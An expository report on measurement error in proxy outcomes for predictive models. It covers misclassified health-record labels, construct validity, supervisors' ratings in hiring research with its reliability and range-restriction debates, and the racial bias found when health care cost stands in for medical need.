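# Measurement error in proxy outcomes and the validity of predictive models used for human decisions

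## Target outcomes, proxy outcomes and how error passes into a decision

Hospitals, courts, employers and welfare agencies use statistical models to forecast what will happen to a person, and then act on the forecast. To build such a model, developers need records of what happened to people in the past, but these records often contain something close to the outcome of interest rather than the outcome itself.

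Dutch family doctors' records give a small example. In 2022 van Os, Kanning and colleagues, in *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, used them to forecast the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke among 89,491 patients aged 40 to 65. A doctor who learns of such an event may enter a diagnosis code, or may put the patient on an anti-clotting drug and never enter the code. When the researchers counted either trace as an event, 7.5% of the patients in the training data had one. When they counted diagnosis codes alone, the rate fell to 3.4%, and the model trained on those codes gave risks that were too low. Yet it could tell who was at greater risk than whom almost as well as before. Its c-statistic was 0.66 against 0.67. (The c-statistic is, roughly, the share of pairs of patients in which the one who has the event, or has it sooner,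 also has the higher predicted risk; guessing gives 0.5.)

So a doctor who called in the riskiest tenth of patients for a check-up would do about equally well with either model. But if the doctor treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, using the diagnosis-code model would leave out many patients who qualify. The fuller record is also imperfect, because Dutch doctors prescribed aspirin, one of the drugs on the list, for pain and stable angina too.

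The target outcome, Y*, is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, here a real heart attack or stroke. The proxy outcome, Y, is the recorded variable that a model learns to predict instead, which machine-learning papers usually call the label. Outcome measurement error is the gap between the two. The notation comes from *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which lists several pairs of target and proxy: medical need and the cost of care, recidivism and rearrest, creditworthiness and loan default, and job performance and supervisors' reviews.

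A careful panel of cardiologists could determine in most cases whether a heart attack happened. Medical need and job performance, by contrast, are constructs, concepts that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Both kinds of target require assumptions about how the target Y* and other factors produce the proxy Y, and a stated set of such assumptions is a measurement model. "Every heart attack gets a diagnosis code" is a simple but inaccurate measurement model. A prediction model is a function, learned from data, that forecasts an outcome from x, the things known about a person beforehand. Developers usually put their effort into the prediction model and leave the measurement model unstated, which amounts to assuming that Y equals Y*. Guerdan and colleagues treat measurement and prediction as separate steps, and they point out that research on human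 decisions aided by AI commonly scores both people and models against whatever "ground truth" labels the dataset contains.

### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because intelligence and anxiety are constructs for which a test score is only a proxy. They divide the quality of a measure into reliability (whether repeating the measurement would give the same result) and validity (whether it measures the right thing).

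Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that would recur if the measurement were repeated. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate the idea with a survey respondent who watches three hours of television a day but answers two hours on one occasion and four on another. Classical test theory treats each answer as a stable "true score" plus an error that changes from one occasion to the next, and defines reliability as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the answers. If the variance of true scores across people is 8 and the errors add 2, reliability is 8/10, or 0.8.

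Some measures in official use are unreliable. "Value-added" models estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recounts the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

The name "true score" is misleading, though, because the true score includes any error that repeats consistently. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is perfectly reliable, and so is a clinic that never codes strokes in its nursing-home patients. Chew and colleagues note that an ambiguous item can lead several data annotators to make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

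Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture, which even a stable measure may fail to do. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), is the standard account. The usual way to validate a test was to correlate it with a criterion, an outcome accepted as the standard. That works when an employer wants to know whether skill at moving blocks predicts output on the job, but not when the criterion is as doubtful as the test.

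Their example is a drawing test in which a patient who counts the dots on a figure supposedly shows "compulsive rigidity". The obvious criterion is a psychiatrist's rating. But suppose the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid, and the deciding factor was that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters, so calling one the test and the other the criterion is only a habit of speech. In a predictive model, the training label serves as the criterion, as the psychiatrist's rating does here.

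Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down what a construct should and should not be related to, and then checking whether those relations hold. They called the web of expected relations a nomological network. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The high correlations support reading the test as a measure of anxiety, and the low ones make it hard to argue that it measures academic ambition instead.

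A test's validity is a matter of degree. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. These figures put the relevant share between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range.

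Anastasi, another writer on testing, disagreed, holding that to claim a test measures "anything over and above its criterion is pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl answered that an inference from a pattern of correlations is more than speculation, provided that the steps are public and repeated negative results count against the claim. Anastasi's rule is easy to apply, but for a predictive model it rules out asking whether the label measures the target outcome, because the label would be its own standard.

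Jacobs and Wallach applied this vocabulary to computational systems. They argue that developers of these systems tend to treat a construct and its stand-in as the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, four of which matter most for a proxy outcome.

A measure has content validity if it covers all of the construct and nothing else. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but it leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so it understates the status of an artist with a fortune and a small income. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct already known to be valid. Value-added scores can fail here too. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement between measures is weak evidence of validity if they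 share a flaw, as when two recidivism scores both rely on arrests.

A measure lacks discriminant validity if it tracks things it should not, or tracks related things too closely. Socioeconomic status is somewhat related to gender because of the pay gap, but a measure of status that correlated perfectly with gender would be measuring gender. Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts other things that are related to the construct but were not used to build the measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from out-of-sample prediction, the usual test in machine learning. A model may predict next year's health care cost very well from this year's cost, but that does not show that cost predicts anything else.

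### Error in a numerical outcome

How much harm a flawed proxy does depends on the kind of error. For a numerical outcome, such as a cost or a rating, write

Y = Y* + e

where e is the error. With plenty of data, a flexible model trained to minimise squared error learns the average of Y among people who share the same x. Averages add, so

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + E[e | x].

If the error averages zero at every value of x, the last term vanishes and the model learns what it would have learned from the target outcome itself, because even large errors in individual records cancel out on average. With the extra scatter, however, developers need more data to estimate that average equally precisely, and the model explains a smaller share of the variation in Y. Economists have long known this result for linear regression. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) describes it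 and adds that the same kind of error in a predictor does bias the estimate, usually towards zero.

Now suppose the error has a mean d(x) that depends on the predictors. The model learns E[Y* | x] + d(x), and more data makes its estimate of that sum more precise without removing d(x). Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. If, for example, men add two centimetres on average and women add one, a model trained on a million profiles to predict height from sex and age will overestimate the average height of both sexes and overstate the difference between them by a centimetre.

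An error with the same average size for everybody does less harm, because it shifts all predictions equally and keeps their order. Two people can change places in the ranking only if d(x) differs between them by more than their true difference. Reliability can be close to 1 even when the proxy contains a persistent error related to the predictors, because reliability is lowered by temporary errors, which do the least damage to predictions of a numerical outcome.

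### Error in a yes/no outcome

Most outcomes in medicine, criminal justice and child protection are events that either happen or do not, and the reassuring result for error that averages zero does not hold for them. If the event happened, the record can only be right or too low, and if it did not, the record can only be right or too high. The error therefore depends on the truth and cannot average zero at every level of risk. Meyer and Mittag warn in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* that the resulting bias can be pronounced.

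Let a be the rate of false records, the probability that the record shows an event when none took place. Let b be the rate of missed ones, the probability that a real event leaves no record. (Medical papers usually give the complements: sensitivity is 1 − b and specificity 1 − a.) Assume for now that both are the same for everyone. A recorded event can then come about in two ways. Either the event happened and somebody recorded it, or it did not happen and a false record arose:

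P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − b) · P(Y* = 1 | x) + a · (1 − P(Y* = 1 | x)).

Collecting terms gives

P(Y = 1 | x) = a + (1 − a − b) · P(Y* = 1 | x).

The left side is what a good model of the proxy predicts. The right side is a straight line in the true risk, with intercept a and slope 1 − a − b. The line slopes upward as long as a + b is below 1. Hausman calls this a fairly weak requirement, since the record only has to be some guide, on average, to what happened. At a + b = 1 the record would carry no information, and above 1 the ranking would be reversed.

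Because the line slopes upward, the predictions rank people in the same order as their true risks, but nearly every number changes. With a at 2% and b at 40%, the slope is 0.58, and true risks of 3%, 10%, 20% and 40% become predictions of 3.7%, 7.8%, 13.6% and 25.2%. Predictions are slightly too high for true risks below a/(a + b), about 4.8% here, and too low for risks above it. Differences between people also shrink by a fraction a + b, which is 42% in this example.

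The effect of these errors on a decision depends on the decision rule. If a programme has room for 3% of the people it scores and takes those with the highest predictions, constant errors do not change its list, because they leave the order the same. They do matter if a clinic offers treatment to everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. In the example just given, a person with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of (0.20 − 0.02)/0.58, or 31%, so the clinic turns away everyone whose true risk is between 20% and 31%. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event occurs. *Calibration*, a 2019 paper on medical prediction, notes that studies check calibration far less often than ranking.

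The Dutch records are consistent with this pattern. Every event with a diagnosis code also counts under the broader definition, so relative to that definition a is zero. From the two event rates, 1 − b is about 3.4/7.5, or 0.45. If the missed events were spread evenly, a patient with a 20% risk would get a prediction of about 9%. The nearly equal c-statistics suggest that the spread was fairly even, but a c-statistic averages over all pairs of patients and would barely change if patients were ranked wrongly only within a small group.

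Anyone who knows a and b can repair the damage, by turning the formula round,

P(Y* = 1 | x) = (P(Y = 1 | x) − a) / (1 − a − b),

or by moving the threshold to match. One threshold needs no repair. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that when false and missed records are equally likely for any given person, a cut-off at exactly 50% still separates the same people, even if the error rate differs from person to person. That is some comfort to a developer who sorts images into two classes. It is less use in medicine, where treatment thresholds tend to lie well below 50% and where errors in health records, according to *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, a 2020 study of British primary care, are more often missed cases than false ones.

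Constant error rates are the kind case. The same derivation goes through when a and b vary with x, and Menon and colleagues state it in that general form:

P(Y = 1 | x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) · P(Y* = 1 | x).

People with different error rates now sit on different straight lines, and a person on a flat line can fall below a person on a steep one.

In this example, some events go unrecorded, but every recorded event really happened. Person A has a true risk of 30% and belongs to a group in which 40% of events go unrecorded, perhaps because its members live far from a clinic. Person B has a true risk of 20% and belongs to a group in which every event is recorded. A model that has learned the proxy perfectly will predict a risk of 0.6 × 30% = 18% for A and 20% for B. If the programme has only one place, it will go to B, even though A's true risk is higher.

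A and B change places in the ranking as soon as the record misses more than a third of the events in A's group. If it misses 40%, anyone in that group needs a true risk 1.67 times as high as someone in B's group to get the same score. The "top 3%" rule, which constant errors did not affect, therefore fails too, and the list includes too many people whose events are well recorded.

Ordinary recalibration does not help, because raising all the predictions by a common factor leaves A ranked below B. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on methods for checking proxies, makes the same distinction, stating that an analyst can correct miscalibration after the fact but that poor ranking requires a better proxy or a retrained model. Dividing A's 18% by 0.6 would restore the 30%, but the analyst would have to know the 0.6 and which people it applies to.

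Error rates that vary between people do not always change the ranking. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking is preserved if the error rates depend only on a person's true risk and are highest for people near 50%, with a further condition on the gap between the two rates. They have in mind annotators who make mistakes on hard cases, such as a badly written digit. There is little reason to expect that pattern when the error depends on which clinic a person can reach.

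### Accuracy on held-out data

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are records they set aside before training. This test is good at detecting a model that has memorised its training cases, but it cannot detect measurement error in the proxy, because the held-out records come from the same clinics with the same recording habits.

Among 1,000 people like A in the held-out data, 300 would have the event but only 180 would have a record of it. The model's prediction of 18% matches the recorded rate, so the model looks perfectly calibrated for them. Among 1,000 people like B, 200 would have a recorded event, which matches the prediction of 20%. Both predictions therefore appear correct, and so does the ranking of B above A. A model that gave A the correct risk of 30% would seem to overstate it by 12 percentage points, and a developer who chose the model with the best held-out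 score would discard it.

A mediocre score does not reveal errors in the recorded outcome either, because weak predictors can produce the same score. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that constant error rates in a yes/no outcome pull the area under the ROC curve (AUC, here the same as the c-statistic) towards 0.5. For example, if one in ten recorded events is false and one in twenty people without a record did have the event, a model whose true AUC is 0.80 scores about 0.76.

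More data would not determine the true risk. With unlimited records, one could learn P(Y = 1 | x) exactly, at 18% for people like A, but that figure is consistent with a true risk of 18% if recording is perfect, 30% if 40% of events are missed, or 36% if half are missed. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together do not determine the answer.

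Stronger assumptions make it possible to estimate a and b from the flawed records alone. Hausman describes a method that works if both rates are constant and the true risk follows a curve of known shape. The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues uses the range of the predictions. If some people are certain to have the event and others are certain not to, the highest prediction approaches 1 − b and the lowest approaches a. But hardly any 50-year-old is certain to have a heart attack within ten years, and assuming constant rates rules out the error that put B ahead of A.

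Otherwise the information has to come from outside the record. *proxymate* relies on validation data, a sample that includes observations of both the target outcome and the proxy. Where no such sample exists, *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries to recover the true outcome from additional proxies, but it has to assume that these are unaffected by whatever distorts the main record.

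## Supervisors' ratings as a measure of job performance

Psychologists have been testing job applicants for about a century, and they usually judge a test by how well its scores predict the ratings that supervisors later give the people hired. They call the correlation between score and rating the test's "validity", a narrower sense of the word than in "construct validity". In this report's notation, job performance is Y* and the supervisor's rating is Y.

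Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Ratings by co-workers appeared to agree even less.

### The criterion problem

In psychology, "the criterion problem" is the difficulty of finding a good criterion to check a test against. A criterion is deficient if it misses part of the job and contaminated if it reflects something other than performance.

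It is hard to measure a supermarket cashier's performance without either leaving out part of the job or including irrelevant influences. A shop can count the items a cashier scans per minute, and this count is quite stable. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites data in which cashiers' speeds in one week correlated 0.80 with their speeds in another, and a four-week composite had a reliability of 0.95. But scanning speed is a deficient measure because it leaves out whether the cashier is polite, gives the right change or helps a colleague. A supervisor can take all of that into account, but may also be swayed by liking the cashier or by having seen them on a bad day.

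It is often unclear even what a rating was meant to measure. Psychologists now define performance to include the tasks of the job, "citizenship" (such as helping others) and counterproductive behaviour (such as theft). Sackett and colleagues complain that published studies commonly don't document which of these the supervisors rated. A study may describe performance only as a composite of eight items.

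The choice of criterion can also change which test looks best. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers carry out set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each correct step. Most soldiers presumably tried hard for the short time they were watched, so the exercise measured what they could do at their best. A supervisor's rating better reflects their everyday performance, which depends more on effort. Sackett and colleagues therefore expect tests of cognitive ability to predict performance in the observed exercise better than everyday performance.

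### Correcting for unreliable ratings

If random error is the only flaw in the ratings, the correlation between test and rating understates the correlation between test and performance. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much.

Let X be the test score and let Y = Y* + e, where the error e is unrelated to both X and Y*. The covariance of X with Y is then the same as its covariance with Y*, because the error adds nothing to it. But ratings vary more than true performance does. If R is the reliability of the ratings, the standard deviation of Y* is √R times that of Y. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

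corr(X, Y) = √R · corr(X, Y*),

and therefore

corr(X, Y*) = corr(X, Y) / √R.

This is the correction for attenuation, applied to the outcome only. Psychologists don't usually correct for error in the test here, because the employer has to choose people using the test as it is.

We can estimate the reliability, R, from two supervisors' ratings of the same workers. If the supervisors' errors are independent and equally large, their ratings share only true performance, and the correlation between them equals R. To correct an observed correlation, we divide it by the square root of R. If R is 0.52, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25/0.72, or 0.35. If R is 0.80, as it was for one week of the cashiers' scanning speed, the correlation becomes only 0.28. Sackett and colleagues point out that a cautious analyst with two equally good estimates of R should use the higher one, because it gives a smaller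 correction.

The corrected correlation measures how closely test scores track performance, but it does not improve the prediction for any applicant. Suppose ratings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on the test. With a correlation of 0.25, the predicted rating is 52.5, or 2.5 points above the mean. True performance has a higher correlation with the test, 0.35, but a smaller standard deviation, 7.2, so the applicant's predicted true performance is also 2.5 points above the mean. The employer gets the same prediction and the same ranking of applicants as before.

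### What disagreement between supervisors means

Psychologists have argued about the size of R and its meaning. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, pooled 132 samples with a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating the result, and found an average of 0.65. The average was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, so they advise against using one figure for all jobs. Correcting with an R of 0.65 raises the observed 0.25 to 0.31 instead of 0.35.

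That difference is modest, but it can matter in rankings of selection methods. Sackett and colleagues first estimated the validity of assessment centres, in which candidates work through simulated tasks, at 0.29, using a reliability of 0.60. They then switched to a reliability of 0.46, taken from an early conference version of the research by Zhou and colleagues, because employers use assessment centres mainly for managers. This raised the estimate to 0.33. With the 0.57 that Zhou and colleagues eventually published for managers, the estimate is 0.30.

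Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, raised the more basic objection that differences between raters are largely systematic and so should not be treated as random error. They showed that the correlation between two raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability. For example, if one supervisor sees a nurse with patients and another sees her paperwork, both may be right, but the formula counts their disagreement as error and the estimate is too low. The estimate can be too high when both supervisors favour people who went to the same university as they did, because the formula counts their shared prejudice as true performance.

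Murphy and DeShon preferred generalizability theory, which divides the variation in ratings among several sources, such as the worker, the rater and the pairing of the two, instead of splitting it into truth and error. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that correlations between raters are an index of reliability. They argued that Murphy and DeShon's objection would rule out the traditional measurement models for job ratings and for other measures in the field. In a rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, Murphy and DeShon defended the generalizability model as more realistic than the traditional one.

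The title of the reply is fair, because a prejudice that two supervisors share makes their ratings less valid, not less reliable. The formula therefore corrects only for error that differs from one supervisor to the next, and results "corrected for measurement error" can still reflect a shared prejudice.

Another criticism is that the correction makes the science look better than it is. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, observe that in earlier research, researchers could explain at most roughly 16% of the variance in job performance, while many later studies report that a single predictor explains 16% to 36%. They attribute much of the increase to lower statistical standards rather than better tests. In the example above, squaring the correlations gives 6% of the variance in ratings and 12% of the variance in true performance.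 Both figures can be correct, but nobody has observed the 12%, which depends on the assumption that the errors in ratings are random.

### The dispute over range restriction

Validity studies also lack ratings for the applicants an employer rejected. This is a case of selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for people who received a particular decision. If a firm hires only high scorers, scores vary less among its employees than among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it makes the correlation between score and rating lower among employees than it would be among all applicants.

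They correct for it with U, the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. In the simplest case, where the firm hired on the test alone, an observed correlation r becomes

U · r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

The correction raises a correlation of 0.35 to 0.49 when U is 1.5, but only to 0.37 when U is 1.05. It can therefore change the estimate more than the choice between a reliability of 0.52 and one of 0.65.

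For over twenty years the standard source on hiring tests was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51, near the top of the list. In 2022 Sackett and his colleagues argued that such summaries had overcorrected. Few studies report U, so researchers had applied the average U from those that did to all of them. The studies that report U are mostly "predictive" ones, in which researchers test applicants and later collect ratings of those hired. But about 80% of studies are "concurrent", meaning that researchers test people who already work for the firm. Those people were hired on some other basis, so their scores on the new test should be only slightly restricted. Sackett and his colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating U, a policy they call conservative estimation.

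The table gives some of the old and new estimates. Newer data also account for part of the change in some rows. The last column gives the tenth percentile of validity across settings, because a method with a good average can do poorly in a particular firm.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Tenth percentile (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
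| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, weights set from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The revised validities change how an employer would build a selection system. Sackett and colleagues combined six common methods in a regression. With the older validities, cognitive ability had the largest weight, 0.40, and leaving it out lowered the validity of the combination from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised validities, its weight was 0.23, and leaving it out lowered the combination's validity by only 0.05. White and Black test-takers' average scores differ by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and 0.23 on structured interviews, so the weight on cognitive ability strongly affects who gets hired.

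Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that range restriction in concurrent studies can be considerable. They argued that the basis on which a firm originally hired its staff may correlate as highly as 0.90 with the new test, that it is not unusual for firms to hire 30% of applicants or fewer, and that Sackett and his colleagues' method underestimated the restriction. Sackett's group answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favour correcting wherever the necessary information exists. Most concurrent studies don't say how the firm chose its employees, and the group thought the situations Oh and colleagues described were uncommon.

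Both sides accept the formula but disagree about the value of U, which most of the original studies never recorded. Making no correction assumes that U is 1, which is also a guess, though a cautious one if the aim is to avoid overclaiming. This assumption is less satisfactory for ranking methods, because a method may rank lower either because it predicts less well or because the employees in its studies were more alike. Partly for this reason, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading".

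Newer data suggest lower correlations between cognitive test scores and job performance, at least for present-day hiring. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the average correlation at 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after, based on 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. Sackett and colleagues suggest that employers now count more teamwork and helpfulness as performance than factories once did. If so, the decline comes partly from a change in the criterion.

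Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, offer the spread of higher education as another explanation. When most applicants for a job hold a similar degree, their test scores vary less than those of the working population. They found that researchers had overcorrected by comparing employees with national norms instead of recent applicants for the same kind of job, and that range restriction corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. This supports small corrections today but does not show what U was in a factory in 1960.

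One of the most accurate corrections for range restriction requires knowing how much more job ratings would vary if the firm had hired every applicant. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses an older method to estimate this and tests the combination on simulated data. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for continuing to use cognitive ability tests in hiring and admissions.

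### When the ratings are biased

Both corrections leave systematic error in the ratings alone, and the correction for unreliability can make its effect look larger.

In a hypothetical workforce, half the workers belong to group A and half to group B, and true performance has the same spread in each group. Ratings start with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.52, which is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings. If every supervisor then rates members of group B half a standard deviation too low (a size invented to make the effect easy to see), the correlation rises to 0.55 because the supervisors share the bias.

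A predictor that identified only which group a person belongs to would have zero correlation with true performance but a correlation of 0.24 with the ratings. Dividing by the square root of 0.55 gives a "corrected" validity of 0.33, equal to the revised figure for work sample tests. An analyst who saw only the ratings could not tell this predictor from a useful one.

A model trained on these ratings would learn the bias through any predictors that reveal group membership, such as school or neighbourhood. Leaving group membership out of the model or adding more data would not prevent this.

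Differences between supervisors can also bias a model. If strict and lenient supervisors are spread evenly over the workforce, their differences average out. But if the strictest supervisor runs the night shift, night workers will get lower ratings than day workers who perform equally well, and a model that uses night availability as a predictor will give lower scores to applicants who can work nights. Murphy and DeShon cite clear evidence that systematic rater effects exist. How much these effects bias a particular model depends on whether they are correlated with its predictors, which an average correlation between raters does not show.

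### Hiring models and their labels

Long before machine learning, employers used a kind of hiring model based on biodata, which are questionnaires about applicants' past experience. Experts decide how much each answer counts in "rationally keyed" biodata, while the weights in "empirically keyed" biodata come from data on which answers went with better outcomes among earlier workers. Sackett and colleagues put the average validity at 0.38 for empirically keyed biodata and 0.22 for rationally keyed biodata.

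The empirical kind may do better because its developers can find things in the data about good workers that experts overlook. But they choose the weights to predict a criterion such as supervisors' ratings, and the validity studies also test the questionnaire against ratings. If supervisors prefer people who played team sports, asking about team sports can raise the questionnaire's validity whether or not those people work better. Checking the weights on new employees would not reveal this bias if the same preference shaped their ratings. The 0.16 advantage is therefore good evidence that the method predicts ratings, but weaker evidence that it predicts performance.

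Newer systems automatically score recorded video interviews, games and essays. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues wrote that they wanted to compare these systems with older methods, but that not enough validity evidence had accumulated yet. Such evidence would be weaker than it appears if the studies measured job performance only by supervisors' ratings.

Developers can also train a model on past hiring decisions, which are plentiful because every application ends in one. The label then records what a recruiter thought of an applicant, not how the person worked. If the recruiters relied on unstructured interviews, the average validity of 0.19 in the table above gives a rough idea of how good their judgment was. A model that imitates many recruiters might do somewhat better than a typical recruiter because their individual whims partly cancel out, but it would still reproduce any preference they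 share.

Retention, meaning whether a new employee is still there after, say, a year, at least records something that happened after hiring. It may even be the target outcome for an employer worried about the cost of replacing staff. But it is a contaminated proxy for performance, because good workers leave for better offers and mediocre ones stay. Like ratings, it can also carry a supervisor's bias into the model. If a manager treats one group badly and its members quit, a model trained on retention will predict that similar applicants won't last, and the firm will hire fewer of them.

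To find out whether ratings are biased, an employer needs another measure of the same people's work, such as the army's observed tasks. If two groups do equally well when a trained observer marks each step, but supervisors rate one group lower, the ratings may be biased, or the groups may differ in everyday effort, which the observed tasks would miss. Records of ordinary work, such as the cashiers' scanning speeds over several weeks, could help the employer distinguish between these explanations, provided the two groups worked under similar conditions.

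## Health care cost as a measure of medical need

Hospitals hold bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, whereas employers rarely have a second measure of the same people's work to compare with supervisors' ratings. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, used such hospital records to examine a commercial model that predicts the cost of care. Health systems use the model to find patients with great medical need.

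American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited because the help is expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets them. Industry estimates suggest that these tools are used to score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

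The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who saw some information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help. The researchers had scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of whom had insurance.

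The model predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from one year of insurance claims. Its inputs included diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Its stated goal, however, was to predict complex health needs, so medical need is the target outcome, Y*, and cost is the proxy, Y.

### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked calibration by race would have seen gaps of 3% and 4%, and would probably not have investigated further.

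The researchers then compared patients' scores with their health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a difference that earlier research links to a 7.6% higher death rate. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which earlier research links to a 30% higher death rate.

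Both results can be true because the two groups differ in how much care people receive when they are ill. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions, so part of the $1,801 gap came from differences in which illnesses people had.

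A simple measurement model shows what this does to the scores. Let H be the number of conditions, and suppose that each one adds s dollars to a patient's average cost:

E[Y | H] = c + s · H for white patients,

E[Y | H] = c + s · H − 1,801 for Black patients.

If a Black patient and a white patient have the same expected cost, the right-hand sides are equal, and the Black patient must have 1,801/s more conditions. If s is $3,000, a round number chosen for illustration, the difference is 0.6 of a condition. The straight line is a simplification, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, said in a talk that where the algorithm goes right is one clue to where it goes wrong. A more accurate prediction of cost only reproduces the gap more faithfully.

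Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because they included last year's costs, which reflected the same gap in care.

Equally ill people in the sample cost different amounts, and insurance can't be the main reason, since everyone had it. Obermeyer and colleagues list barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, child care and jobs that are hard to leave for an appointment. They also cite research on doctors' perceptions of Black patients and on Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients also had fewer operations in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but spent more on emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if people get treatment late.

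*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a mismeasured proxy is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. The hospital's data support the second point, since the researchers found the problem only when they looked at a second outcome.

### Retraining the model on other outcomes

To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models predicted total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year, respectively. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give the percentage of all costs, or of all conditions,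 that those patients accounted for.

| Outcome the model predicts | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group almost doubled, from 14.1% to 26.7%, when the model predicted chronic conditions instead of cost and the rest of the method stayed the same.

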